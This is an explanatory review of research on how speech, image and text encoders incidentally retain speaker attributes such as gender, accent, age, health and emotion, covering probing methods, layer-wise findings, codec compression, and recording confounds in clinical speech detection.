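# Personal attributes that speech, image and text encoders retain unasked: privacy, fairness, auditing and removal

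## What does it mean for a model to encode something about a speaker that nobody asked for?

Systems that transcribe speech, recognise images or search text first use an encoder to turn the input into numbers. The list of numbers (a vector) that one of the encoder's layers produces for an input is called a representation. Engineers judge an encoder by the task they built it for, so they consider a speech encoder good if it leads to correct transcripts. But a voice recording also contains information besides the words, and much of it remains in the representation. From the numbers inside a transcription model, researchers can often work out whether the speaker is a man or a woman and, with less certainty, how old they are or whether English is their first language.

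Properties like these, along with health and emotional state, are speaker attributes. Incidental encoding is when a representation that serves some other task also contains them. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, gave an early general description of this, mostly from images and text. They named it "overlearning", meaning that a model with a simple training objective also learns to recognise sensitive things outside that objective. Speech is the easiest illustration, because every spoken word is in somebody's voice.

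### One recording, step by step

A computer stores ten seconds of someone reading aloud as a waveform of 160,000 numbers, or 16,000 measurements per second. wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from Facebook AI (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), runs seven layers of small sliding filters over the waveform. Together, the layers advance 320 measurements at a time, producing one vector every 20 milliseconds. Each vector covers 25 milliseconds, so the sound covered by neighbouring vectors overlaps slightly. The ten seconds become about 500 vectors, called frames.

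The frames then pass through a stack of transformer layers, 12 in the smaller version of the model and 24 in the larger. Each layer recalculates the vector for each frame using all the other frames, so the vector for one instant comes to depend on the whole recording. The number of frames stays the same, and in the larger version each frame has 1,024 numbers at every layer. After the last layer, a final step scores each frame against the letters of the alphabet, and a decoding rule merges repeated letters and drops blanks to leave a transcript. The usual measure of quality is the word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The best wav2vec 2.0 model reached a WER of 1.8% on clean audiobook recordings.

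Researchers who study the speaker usually take the output of one layer, before the model produces a transcript, and average its 500 vectors into one. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) explain in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* that individual speech sounds change from frame to frame and should cancel out, while whatever holds steady over the whole utterance should remain. Averaging also discards the temporal structure of the speech, as Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) point out in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, where they reduced each clip to a single vector of 1,024 numbers per layer.

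### The encoders that recur

Three families of speech encoder account for most of the research, and they differ mainly in what their training rewards.

wav2vec 2.0 learns from audio without transcripts. Training hides about half of the frames, and for each hidden frame the model has to pick the true sound out of a line-up with 100 wrong candidates.

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) also fills in hidden stretches of sound, but by predicting labels for them. An algorithm creates the labels by sorting short slices of audio into groups by similarity, with 100 groups in the first round of training and 500 later. WavLM (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps this task but mixes noise or a second voice into some of the training clips, so the model has to follow the main speaker. Its designers wanted it to preserve speaker identity, so WavLM is a partial exception to "nobody asked".

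Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to predict transcripts directly, using 680,000 hours of audio with accompanying text from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Whisper's encoder takes in a spectrogram (the energy in 80 frequency bands, every 10 milliseconds) of a 30-second segment, and a second network, the decoder, produces the text from the encoder's representations. The other two families need further training on transcribed speech, known as fine-tuning, before they can transcribe.

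### Why the voice stays in

The training objective of wav2vec 2.0 is short enough to write down:

L = L_m + αL_d

L_m is the penalty for choosing the wrong candidate from the line-up. L_d is the penalty for underusing part of the model's inventory of sound units, and α is a weight that Baevski and colleagues set to 0.1. Neither term refers to the speaker, so revealing the speaker's age in the representation adds no penalty.

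Some objectives go further and reward keeping information about the voice. The next sound a person makes depends on both the vowel and the speaker's throat, so a model predicts sound better with information about both. Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, trained a model to predict the spectrum a few frames ahead, and reasoned that such a model can safely discard only information common to the whole training set. They then used its representations to judge whether two clips came from the same person. The error rate was 3.43% for the best layer and 6.64% for a standard feature built for speaker recognition, measured at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common.

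HuBERT's labels have a similar effect for a different reason. According to Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), such labels retain traces of the speaker, so a model must encode those traces to predict the labels well. Their paper, *ContentVec*, cites an accuracy of up to 81.4% for identifying speakers from HuBERT's representations on a standard benchmark.

The reward for encoding the speaker's voice is weaker in wav2vec 2.0. All 100 wrong candidates come from the same recording as the right one, so knowing whose voice it is does not help to tell them apart. Chung and colleagues made this point about a related model. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) examined models whose wrong candidates came from the same speaker and still found speaker information, in directions almost at right angles to those that distinguish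 speech sounds. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found the same arrangement in six trained models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. If the two kinds of information hardly interfere, the task puts little pressure on the model to remove speaker information.

A network can encode a speaker's voice without any training. Mohamed and colleagues tested networks with random weights and could distinguish 40 speakers using single frames better than they could with the late layers of wav2vec 2.0. The voice gets into the representation because it is in the sound, and training determines how much of it remains and in what form.

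Training a model to transcribe speech mostly removes information about the speaker, because, as Chen and colleagues note, speech recognition requires a network to discard speaker characteristics. Herron and colleagues found that this removal was selective. After fine-tuning for transcription, gender and age became much harder to detect in the later layers, while dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status stayed detectable. They hypothesize that dialect remains because it changes which sounds stand for which words, which is useful for transcription. Many of Whisper's training transcripts included the speaker's name, and early versions of the model inserted plausible but nearly always wrong names into their output. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without speaker names.

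An objective can penalise the surplus if its designers want it to. ContentVec, the model of Qian and colleagues, starts from HuBERT and adds a term:

L = L_pred + λL_contr

L_pred is the loss for HuBERT's prediction task. To compute the added term, training makes two copies of each clip, randomly shifts the pitch and resonances of each so that they sound like different people, and penalises the model when their representations differ. λ sets the weight of this penalty. Qian and colleagues warn that removing information about the speaker easily removes some of the words as well. A developer who wants transcripts usually cares more about keeping the words than about removing the speaker, which is a practical reason why most encoders have no such term.

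### How a probe reads an attribute

To find out whether a representation contains an attribute, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the representations of a frozen model as its input. The commonest kind is linear:

scores = Wh + b

Here h is the averaged vector for one clip, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b is one constant per class. With two classes and 1,024 numbers in h, the probe has 2,050 adjustable values, while the roughly 300 million in the encoder stay fixed. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2.0 for "native speaker" and 0.5 for "non-native speaker" become 82% and 18%. The researcher fits W and b on labelled clips and tests the probe on clips it has not seen.

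An attribute is readable if the probe predicts it better than chance. The chance level depends on the sizes of the classes, which are rarely equal. If a test set has 90 clips from native speakers and 10 from non-native speakers, a probe that always predicts "native" is right 90% of the time. Macro-F1 guards against this by computing an F1 score for each class and averaging the scores with equal weight. A class's F1 score is twice its correct hits, divided by the sum of twice its correct hits, its false alarms and its misses.

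| Probe | Native clips correct (of 90) | Non-native clips correct (of 10) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "native" | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin | 45 | 5 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Has found a real signal | 75 | 8 | 83% | 0.69 |

The useless probe has higher accuracy than the informative one, but the informative one has a clearly higher macro-F1. Its macro-F1 is the average of F1 scores of 0.90 for native speakers and 0.48 for non-native speakers, while the useless probe's is the average of 0.95 and zero. The coin's 0.40 also shows that chance is not always 0.50 with two classes, and it is lower still with more classes. In Bourrel and colleagues' data, random guessing among five accent groups gives 0.19, so the 0.54 that their probe reached on wav2vec 2.0 is much better than it looks. It is harder to tell how much a good score shows about the model, because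 the score also depends on the probe and the data.

### An attribute is not an identity

Recognising that a speaker is Maria is a different task from recognising that the speaker is a woman in her sixties. Identity systems reduce a voice to a vector that separates one person from all others. Attributes are properties that many people share, and some change within the hour. *Vox-Profile* (2025), a benchmark for predicting attributes, separates stable ones such as age, sex and accent from changing ones such as emotion and fluency.

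Speaker identity and speaker attributes are easy to confuse in an experiment. To test for identity, a researcher trains on a fixed set of people and asks which of them is talking. A test for attributes has to work on people who were not in the training data. Herron and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes trained to classify speakers into groups did far better on the training speakers than on new ones, because the probes had memorised which individuals belonged to which group. To prevent this, they reduced each representation to five numbers and penalised the probe when those numbers could be used to identify the speaker. The probes could still recover gender easily but were far from perfect on the other attributes. Identity, among more than 1,000 known speakers, was almost perfectly recoverable from the same models. High speaker-recognition scores are therefore rather weak evidence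 of how well a model encodes age or dialect.

### Does the voice travel any further?

Many voice assistants are cascades, in which a recogniser turns speech into a transcript and a language model reads the transcript and replies. The language model receives only the words, which may themselves be revealing, and not whatever the recogniser's encoder retained about the voice. An audio language model takes in the sound directly, so representations of the voice enter the language model itself.

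Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a way to state what the second design could gain. For a given task, the acoustic surplus is

ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

where Y is the correct answer, A the audio and T the transcript, and I(A;Y) measures how much knowing the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. For sorting news stories by topic the surplus is close to zero. For detecting sarcasm it should be large.

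Billa then compared audio language models with cascades that used the same underlying language model, to control for differences in reasoning ability. One audio model, Ultravox, was nearly indistinguishable from its cascade on news topics. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. On a test of emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, where the voice should help, the three audio models with public weights got little out of it, scoring between 30% and 44%, while a cascade built on Whisper scored 52%.

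### Four claims to keep apart

"The model encodes the speaker's gender" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model encodes an attribute if a probe can predict it from the model's representations. Bourrel and colleagues trained probes on Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 to predict the sex that speakers had listed in a public speech collection. The probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.94, where chance was 0.50.

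Testing whether a model uses the information it retains requires changing the representation and observing the effect on the output. Billa did this with concept erasure, a mathematical change to representations meant to make one chosen property unreadable. Erasing the directions that predict text reduced Ultravox's accuracy to 0.3% or less on every task, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered its score on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%, so Ultravox uses the text. Pitch and loudness were also readable through the last layer, but erasing them lowered scores by only 3.1 percentage points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm, and Billa concludes that this information is largely unused. I am less confident in this conclusion than in the result for text, because Billa also found that emotion scores dropped after almost any interference and that the same erasure lowered scores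 more on synthetic speech.

An attribute is extractable if someone else can recover it, which depends on what that person can see. Song and Shmatikov considered a phone that runs the first part of a model and sends only the representation to a server, a setup intended to protect the user's photograph. An eavesdropper with a separate set of labelled faces can train a classifier on representations of those faces and apply it to the intercepted one. This attack recovered race with 62% accuracy from a model trained only to tell men from women, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common group. It worked about equally well when every face in the model's training data was of a single race.

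Finally, someone may be harmed. Bourrel and colleagues found that HuBERT got 11.96% of the words wrong in 36 recordings of native Spanish speakers reading an English passage, and 3.30% in 117 recordings of native English speakers reading the same passage. That gap puts native Spanish speakers who depend on dictation at a disadvantage. These error rates don't show whether accent information inside the encoder causes the gap, and Bourrel and colleagues caution that recording conditions and speaking rate may account for part of it.

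## Which speaker attributes do speech models retain, and where inside them?

Researchers can read gender from almost every speech model they have probed, and accent from most. They can also read age, but only coarsely. The evidence for ethnicity is marginal, and researchers have found no consistent signal for socio-economic background.

Most of the figures come from a few studies. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 encoders from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT families on 1,327 English speakers. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) probed the 32-layer encoder of Whisper-large-v3. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma-4-12B, a Google language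 model with no speech encoder. A single linear step turns each 40-millisecond slice of sound into a vector, and the language model's own 48 layers do all further processing. *Vox-Profile* trained its predictors on a weighted mix of all of a model's layers instead of picking one.

Guessing at random among k classes gives an accuracy of 1/k on average, and a macro-F1 of about 1/k or a little less.

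| Attribute | Source | Model | Recordings | Best layer | Score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Rahul and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | TIMIT, read sentences | 8 of 48 | macro-F1 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Gender | Chiu and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 Large | TextrolSpeech, mostly read speech | 19 of 24 | 99.4% | 50% |
| Gender | Glazer and colleagues | Whisper-large-v3 | LibriSpeech audiobooks | 25 of 32 | 94.6% | 50% |
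| Accent, 4 groups | Glazer and colleagues | Whisper-large-v3 | English Accent Dataset | 22 of 32 | 97.0% | 25% |
| Accent, 16 groups | *Vox-Profile* | Whisper Large | 11 public collections | all combined | F1 0.72 | 0.06 |
| US dialect, 8 regions | Rahul and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | TIMIT | 10 of 48 | macro-F1 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Age, 3 groups | *Vox-Profile* | Whisper Large | 3 public collections | all combined | F1 0.64 | 0.33 |

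### Gender

The gender scores are so close to the maximum that the differences between them are weak evidence about the models. All 11 encoders that Chiu and colleagues compared scored between 98.8% and 99.4% at their best layer. Clips from one person could land in both the training and the validation set, so a probe could have memorised individual voices. Rahul and colleagues kept each speaker on one side of the split, and their probe still reached 0.998. Scores are a little lower on Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of clips from volunteers, where Bourrel and colleagues got 0.92 to 0.94.

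Pitch is probably not the only cue to a speaker's gender. In Gemma, a linear probe recovered pitch well at layer 4 (R² = 0.93, where 1 is perfect) but poorly at the last layer (0.24), while gender was as easy to recover at the last layer as at its best layer. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a voice recognisable by combining one speaker's pitch with another's vocal-tract resonances. Keeping a speaker's resonances preserved 79% of the similarity that a speaker-recognition model found between clips of the same person, while keeping only the pitch preserved 26%. Resonances depend on the size and shape of the throat and mouth, which differ on average between men and women.

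An audio language model may report a speaker's attributes less accurately than a probe can read them from the model's representations. Qwen2-Audio passes the output of a frozen Whisper-large-v3 encoder to a language model. When Glazer and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio for the speaker's gender, it was right 87.8% of the time, against 94.6% for the probe on layer 25 of the encoder. The probe had the advantage of learning from 2,000 labelled examples, but an auditor who only asked the model would still underestimate how much can be read from its representations.

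### Accent and dialect

Accent scores range from slightly above chance to nearly perfect, largely because researchers define accent categories differently. In *Vox-Profile*, Whisper Large scored 0.89 with three groups (North America, the British Isles and everywhere else) and 0.72 with 16. Bourrel and colleagues' best probe, at layer 17 of Whisper-medium, scored 0.70 on five national groups in Common Voice.

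The 97.0% accent accuracy from Whisper-large-v3 needs some caution. Glazer and colleagues chose four very different accents (New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African and Indian). The 97.0% is also a sudden jump at layer 22, since their appendix gives 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Around 80% is a safer estimate, and it is still far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

American regional dialects are much harder to identify. Rahul and colleagues reported a score of 0.25, against a baseline of 0.035 for always answering with the most common region. Random guessing scores up to 0.13, so the margin over chance is about half the margin over their baseline. The researchers suggest that the score is low because TIMIT's eight regions overlap too much, or because one short sentence read aloud contains too little regional variation.

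### Age

Speech models retain adult age less well than the other common attributes. *Vox-Profile* argues that exact age is the wrong target, because a voice changes little between early adulthood and about 60, and listeners judge age only in broad intervals. It used three groups: under 30, 30 to 60, and over 60. Its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. Bourrel and colleagues used five groups, from teens to fifties, and scored no higher than 0.40, where chance was 0.20.

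*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports the same ranking for the vectors that speaker-recognition systems produce, with gender easiest to recover, then accent, then age. It also reports that age and accent often need a nonlinear probe, in which case linear probes would understate how much the vectors retain about them. Herron and colleagues tried nonlinear probes on their own models and found no significant improvement.

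Children's voices differ from adults' because their vocal tracts are still growing. In *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2025) fed features from the layers of four wav2vec 2.0 models to a small convolutional network. On PFSTAR, a set of recordings of British children aged 4 to 14, the best layer gave the correct age, out of 11, for 84.3% of clips. A conventional summary of the sound spectrum, with 26 numbers per frame, gave 80.9%, so the gain from wav2vec 2.0 was modest. Accuracy for gender, which is often thought hard to hear in children, was 94.6%, against 87.6% for the spectral summary.

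Their figures for American children are higher still, at 96.8% for six ages, but easier to doubt. The CMU Kids collection has 5,180 clips from only 76 children. If clips from one child fell on both sides of the 70/30 split, the classifier could have predicted the age by recognising the child's voice. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Age and Gender* (Sinha, Kathania and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with HuBERT, WavLM and Data2Vec, reports that the main findings held with the data split by speaker.

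### Native-speaker status, ethnicity and socio-economic background

Evidence on these attributes comes mainly from Herron and colleagues, who probed the base and large versions of WavLM and two large versions of wav2vec 2.0, one pretrained on English and one on 53 languages. They used two collections of short smart-speaker commands recorded by paid participants. The Sonos data has 170,000 clips, with labels for gender, five age bands and eight dialect groups (six American regions, plus speakers whose first language is Spanish or an Asian language). Meta's Fair-speech data has 26,500 clips, with labels for gender, four age bands, seven ethnic groups, native-speaker status and three levels of socio-economic background.

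The safeguard that stops their probe from memorising individual speakers works as follows. If u is the averaged representation of a clip, the probe first computes

z = M_P u

where M_P is a table of weights that reduces u to five numbers. From z, one classifier predicts the group and another predicts which person is speaking. All the weights train normally until they settle. Then the training procedure reverses the sign of the correction that the speaker classifier sends back to M_P. From that point on, M_P changes in whatever way makes the group easier to predict and the individual harder. Nothing in the chain is nonlinear, so the result is still a linear probe. Using 10 or 50 numbers instead of five gave similar results.

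Dialect, age and native-speaker status were detectable, though less so than gender. Ethnicity was barely detectable in some models and undetectable in others. Socio-economic background was not consistently detectable in any model. Pretraining on 53 languages made little difference.

The two near-failures, on ethnicity and socio-economic background, are weaker evidence than they seem that the models don't retain these attributes. Meta's data has no speaker identifiers, so Herron and colleagues treated each unique combination of attributes as one person, which gave 146 stand-in speakers where Meta reports 593 real ones. If the speaker penalty also used these stand-ins as labels, it would have pushed the probe to remove information about ethnicity and socio-economic background, because both helped define each stand-in. The clips also last only a few seconds and consist of people reading out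 commands, which leaves little room for differences in wording.

### How deep in the model each attribute peaks

Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, located the peaks in 24 speech encoders, using more than 50,000 clips. For each attribute they computed

π = (best layer) / (number of layers)

so 0 is the start of the stack and 1 the end. They wanted to compare transformers with Conformers, which add a small convolutional filter to each transformer layer. Gender peaked on average at 0.28 in transformers and 0.16 in Conformers, and accent at 0.57 and 0.35. Roll and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture, with the training objective as a secondary influence.

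But Roll and colleagues' own figures for individual models suggest that the late peaks are a property of Whisper and not of transformers in general. Twelve of the 17 transformers are versions of Whisper, where gender peaks between 0.28 and 0.41 and accent between 0.58 and 0.75. The other five average 0.15 for gender and 0.34 for accent, almost exactly the Conformer values. Learning from transcripts can't be the whole explanation, because NVIDIA's Canary recognisers do that too, and their gender peaks are at 0.09 to 0.14. Roll and colleagues suggest that Whisper's mixture of tasks rewards keeping cues to the speaker for longer.

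The peak layer, where an attribute is easiest to read, is more informative for accent than for gender. For Whisper-large-v3, Roll and colleagues put the accent peak at about layer 23, and Glazer and colleagues put it at layer 22. Their gender peaks are much further apart, at about layer 13 and layer 25. This gap would be expected if gender stays easy to read across many layers and small differences in the data decide which layer ranks first. Consistent with this, Chiu and colleagues found high gender accuracy at every layer of their encoders.

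In the models Herron and colleagues studied, little besides gender was readable in the earliest layers. Readability rose until just before the middle of the network, at layer 10 of 24 in the large models and layer 5 of 12 in the base model. Zhou and colleagues found that speaker identity peaked earlier, between layers 1 and 5, in WavLM, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper.

### What further training keeps and discards

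The attributes a pretrained encoder keeps depend on the fine-tuning task. Herron and colleagues fine-tuned copies of their models on English clips from Common Voice and probed every layer again. Two copies learned to transcribe with a speaker classifier attached, an approach that earlier researchers had used to improve transcription. In one, a classifier at layer 10 trained the model to keep speakers distinct. In the other, the gradient from a classifier at layer 21 was reversed, which pushed the model to make speakers indistinguishable.

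| Fine-tuning | Gender and age in later layers | Dialect, ethnicity and native status in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | mostly steady | mostly steady |
| Transcription | much less readable | still readable, native status increasingly so |
| Speaker recognition | readable, often more than before | about as before |
| Transcription, rewarding speaker information | more readable than with transcription alone | about the same as with transcription alone |
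| Transcription, penalising speaker information | less readable than with transcription alone | little further loss |

Herron and colleagues extend their explanation for dialect to the other attributes. Non-native speakers may pause in unexpected places, and detecting those pauses helps transcription, whereas a transcription model can ignore the higher pitch of women's and children's voices. The hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the clips they used for fine-tuning differ in kind from the smart-speaker commands they used for probing.

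Results from *Vox-Profile* partly support this. ECAPA-TDNN, a model built to recognise speakers, predicted sex nearly as well as Whisper Large (0.96 against 0.98) but was far worse at telling 16 accents apart (0.36 against 0.72). Even the smallest Whisper model did better on accent (0.48). Age does not fit the pattern, because ECAPA-TDNN scored lowest of all the models on age, although speaker-recognition training should have helped to preserve it.

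Training on text does not always remove gender information. Gender could still be predicted with 94.6% accuracy from layer 25 of Whisper, which was trained on transcripts from the start, and almost perfectly from the last layer of Gemma. The loss that Herron and colleagues measured therefore applies to models that first learn from sound alone and are then adapted to transcription. Even in those models, the middle layers keep the information, so an engineer who reuses a transcription model's intermediate representations also gets the speaker's gender.

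### The last layers of large models

Chiu and colleagues found that in several of the larger pretrained speech models, accuracy at identifying the speaker fell in the middle layers and then rose again. In wav2vec 2.0 Large it was highest at layer 19 of 24, where the probe picked the right one of 1,327 speakers 96.0% of the time. This contradicts the usual assumption that speech encoders move steadily from sound to language and retain little about the speaker at the end.

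A likely reason is that training requires the last layers to fill in the hidden stretches with something close to the original signal. Herron and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the late layers of such models become similar to the first layers again, and that this similarity disappears after fine-tuning for transcription. Gemma, which has to produce text, shows no such recovery. A probe identified the speaker with 99.7% accuracy at layer 6, but only 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at the last layer, close to chance.

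The recovery also depends on model size. In a 12-layer WavLM tested on 98 Mandarin speakers, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell from about 97% in the first layers to about 76% in the last four and did not recover.

### Size, and the part of the recording

Larger speech models retain more information about speaker identity, age and accent, but only slightly more about gender. Among the encoders tested by Chiu and colleagues, the smaller models reached 77% to 84% on speaker identity and the larger ones 95% to 99%, while gender accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. In *Vox-Profile*, scores rose from the smallest to the largest Whisper model, from 0.93 to 0.98 for sex, from 0.52 to 0.64 for age and from 0.48 to 0.72 for 16 accents. Some of this improvement may come from the probe, since a larger model usually produces longer vectors, which give the probe more numbers to work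 with.

How well a probe recovers speaker attributes also depends on which frames it uses. Herron and colleagues compared averaging the whole clip, averaging only the first or last second, and taking a single frame from either end. The whole clip worked best and single frames worst. The first second worked better than the last for every attribute except gender, where the two were about equal. This contradicts an earlier finding that speaker identity concentrates at the end of an utterance. Herron and colleagues note that their clips tend to open with the same wake phrase, which lets the probe compare how different speakers pronounce the same words. Ordinary conversation has no such opening, so their result may not carry over.

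### What survives compression

Many newer speech systems pass sound to a language model as a sequence of codes instead of vectors. The codes often come from a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into entries from fixed lists called codebooks. The first codebook gives a rough version of each slice of sound, and each later one encodes the remaining error. A codec may use as many as 32 codebooks.

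Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, measured how many codebooks each attribute needs in 17 codecs. They rebuilt speech from only the first k codebooks, ran existing attribute classifiers on the result, and checked whether the classifiers gave the same answer as on the original recording. Their measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

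κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of clips with matching answers and p_e the share that would match by chance. They weighted the clips so that differences in classifier accuracy or class sizes between attributes would distort the comparison less. An attribute's depth is then (k − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the codec's total number of codebooks and k is the first point at which κ reaches 90% of its value with all of them. In an eight-codebook codec, an attribute that gets there at the third codebook has a depth of 2/7, or 0.29.

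Sex needed the fewest codebooks, age and voice quality needed the most, and accent fell in between. Widely represented varieties of English needed fewer codebooks than Irish or South African English, which Lee and colleagues tentatively attribute to the mix of accents in the codecs' training data. In codecs that train their first codebook to imitate representations from HuBERT or WavLM, that codebook preserved more information about most attributes, which suggests that the codec inherits some of what the encoder retained.

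The classifiers' predictions are a proxy for what people would hear, and poor sound quality alone could change them. The depth at which a codec is judged to preserve an attribute is also relative to that codec's own best result, so a codec that preserves age badly at every depth can still appear to preserve it early.

Codes made directly from an encoder's output also retain information about the speaker. Zhou and colleagues sorted the output of HuBERT's last layer into groups and kept only a count of how often each group occurred in a clip. From these counts, a classifier picked the right person from a fixed set of Mandarin speakers 41% of the time with 50 groups and 74% with 500. Using more groups produces better speech but retains more information about the speaker. Cutting codebooks to save bandwidth also offers little protection, since information about age and voice quality would degrade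 well before the speaker's sex became hard to detect.

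## Can health and emotion be read from a voice?

Speech encoders retain signs of some illnesses and some information about how emotional a voice sounds. Both are harder to read than gender or accent, and part of the accuracy that studies report comes from differences in the recordings rather than in the speakers.

Volunteers can state their own gender and age, but a label for Parkinson's disease requires a diagnosis. Health datasets are therefore small, often with fewer than 200 people. Researchers may also have recorded the patients and the healthy volunteers under different conditions.

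### How illness changes speech

*SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 27 clinical and emotional speech tasks, groups conditions by the stage of speaking they disrupt. Depression mainly affects what people decide to say and how much energy they put into it. People with depression tend to speak more slowly and quietly, with more pauses and a flatter pitch, according to earlier research reviewed in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026). Alzheimer's disease and aphasia, the loss of language after a stroke or brain injury, make it harder to find words and put them in order. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementia Detection* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in fluency and pausing among the signs of dementia. Dysarthria, weakness or poor coordination of the speech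 muscles, makes speech imprecise and hard to understand. Parkinson's disease often causes a form of dysarthria with a quiet voice and monotonous pitch.

An encoder could pick up any of these because they all change the sound. If one person's recording is 20% silence and another's is 40%, the second has twice the share of silent frames, which shifts the average of all the frames. Slurring changes the frames for the affected consonants, and a transcription model has to cope with it to get the words right. But developers pretrain most speech encoders almost entirely on healthy speech, as Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* An encoder might therefore represent an ill speaker as unusual without separating one illness from another.

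### SLAP

Speech models capture health less well than other attributes, even when they are trained to learn it. Andò, Crabeil and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model, *SLAP*, on 3,000 hours of audio from eight collections. A language model wrote a description of each speaker, for example that he is a Slovak man in his sixties with Parkinson's disease. Training made each clip's vector similar to the vector for its own description and dissimilar to the vectors for other descriptions. Linear probes on SLAP's frozen representations had an average F1 of 69.3% across 38 yes-or-no tasks covering demographics, voice quality and health, but only 57.9% on the health tasks.

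The preprint by Ando, Crabeil and colleagues (2025) gives the scores behind those averages. On the 18 health tasks, which include depression, insomnia and Parkinson's disease, SLAP scored 57.9%, compared with 36.9% for always choosing the most common answer. On demographics, SLAP scored 91.4% and the same strategy 50.8%. A medium-sized Whisper model scored 56.1% on health, although its developers never trained it on health descriptions. A general transcription model therefore also retained most of the health information that the probes could read from SLAP.

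SLAP did better on health tasks from collections it had not seen in pretraining, scoring 79.0%. This is limited evidence of generalisation, because the researchers trained and tested each probe on recordings from the same collection. The probe could still benefit from any difference in how that collection's patients and healthy volunteers were recorded.

### A probe that detects the room

Suppose researchers record 100 patients in a clinic with a humming ventilation system and 100 healthy volunteers at home. They train a probe to detect the illness, but it learns only to detect the hum. They test it on new people from the same two settings, and later other people start to use it.

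| Test group | Probe's answers | Accuracy | Ill people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 new patients in the clinic, 50 new volunteers at home | all correct | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| 100 visitors to the clinic, 10 of them ill | "ill" for everyone | 10% | 10 of 10, with 90 false alarms |
| 100 callers from home, 10 of them ill | "well" for everyone | 90% | 0 of 10 |

Testing on new speakers does not expose the problem, because the new patients also sat in the clinic.

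Something similar happened with the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease, in which people describe a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on only the silences in the recordings, and it detected Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy. After they removed background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on the full recordings. The 82% is close to the results on two cleaned-up versions of the corpus (81% and 78%) and on a separate Mandarin collection (81%).

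Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in five other collections. They used wav2vec 2.0 representations and a weighted F1 score, which gives larger classes more weight. For dysarthria, predictions from stretches without speech scored 0.90 and those from full recordings 0.87. For depression, both scored 0.74. One collection contains only people who stutter, so the researchers instead predicted where each recording took place, and scored 0.89 using the silences.

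The problem is not universal, since silence scored clearly worse than speech in the two Parkinson's collections (0.65 against 0.75, and 0.46 against 0.74). The depression result is also less striking than it looks, because always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on that collection. Stretches without speech can still contain breathing, which illness might affect, so a good score on silence is a strong warning sign of a confound but not proof.

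### Repeated speakers, pooled data and age

Scores rise even more when the same people appear in the training and test data. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, cut interviews with 189 people into short segments and built two training sets of the same size. One shared no speakers with the test set, while the other included different segments from the 38 people in the test set. A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to detect depression was right 97.65% of the time with the overlap and 58.74% without it. With the overlap, the model could memorise voices and their labels, as Herron and colleagues' ordinary probes did. The lower figure is poor, because labelling everyone "not depressed" would be right for 70% of the participants.

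Pooling several small collections to get more speakers creates another shortcut. *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) combined five depression collections in English, Italian and Mandarin, with 590 people in total. The share of depressed participants ranged from 11% to 52% across collections, so a classifier that detects only which collection a clip comes from can do well by giving high scores to everyone in the collection with the highest share.

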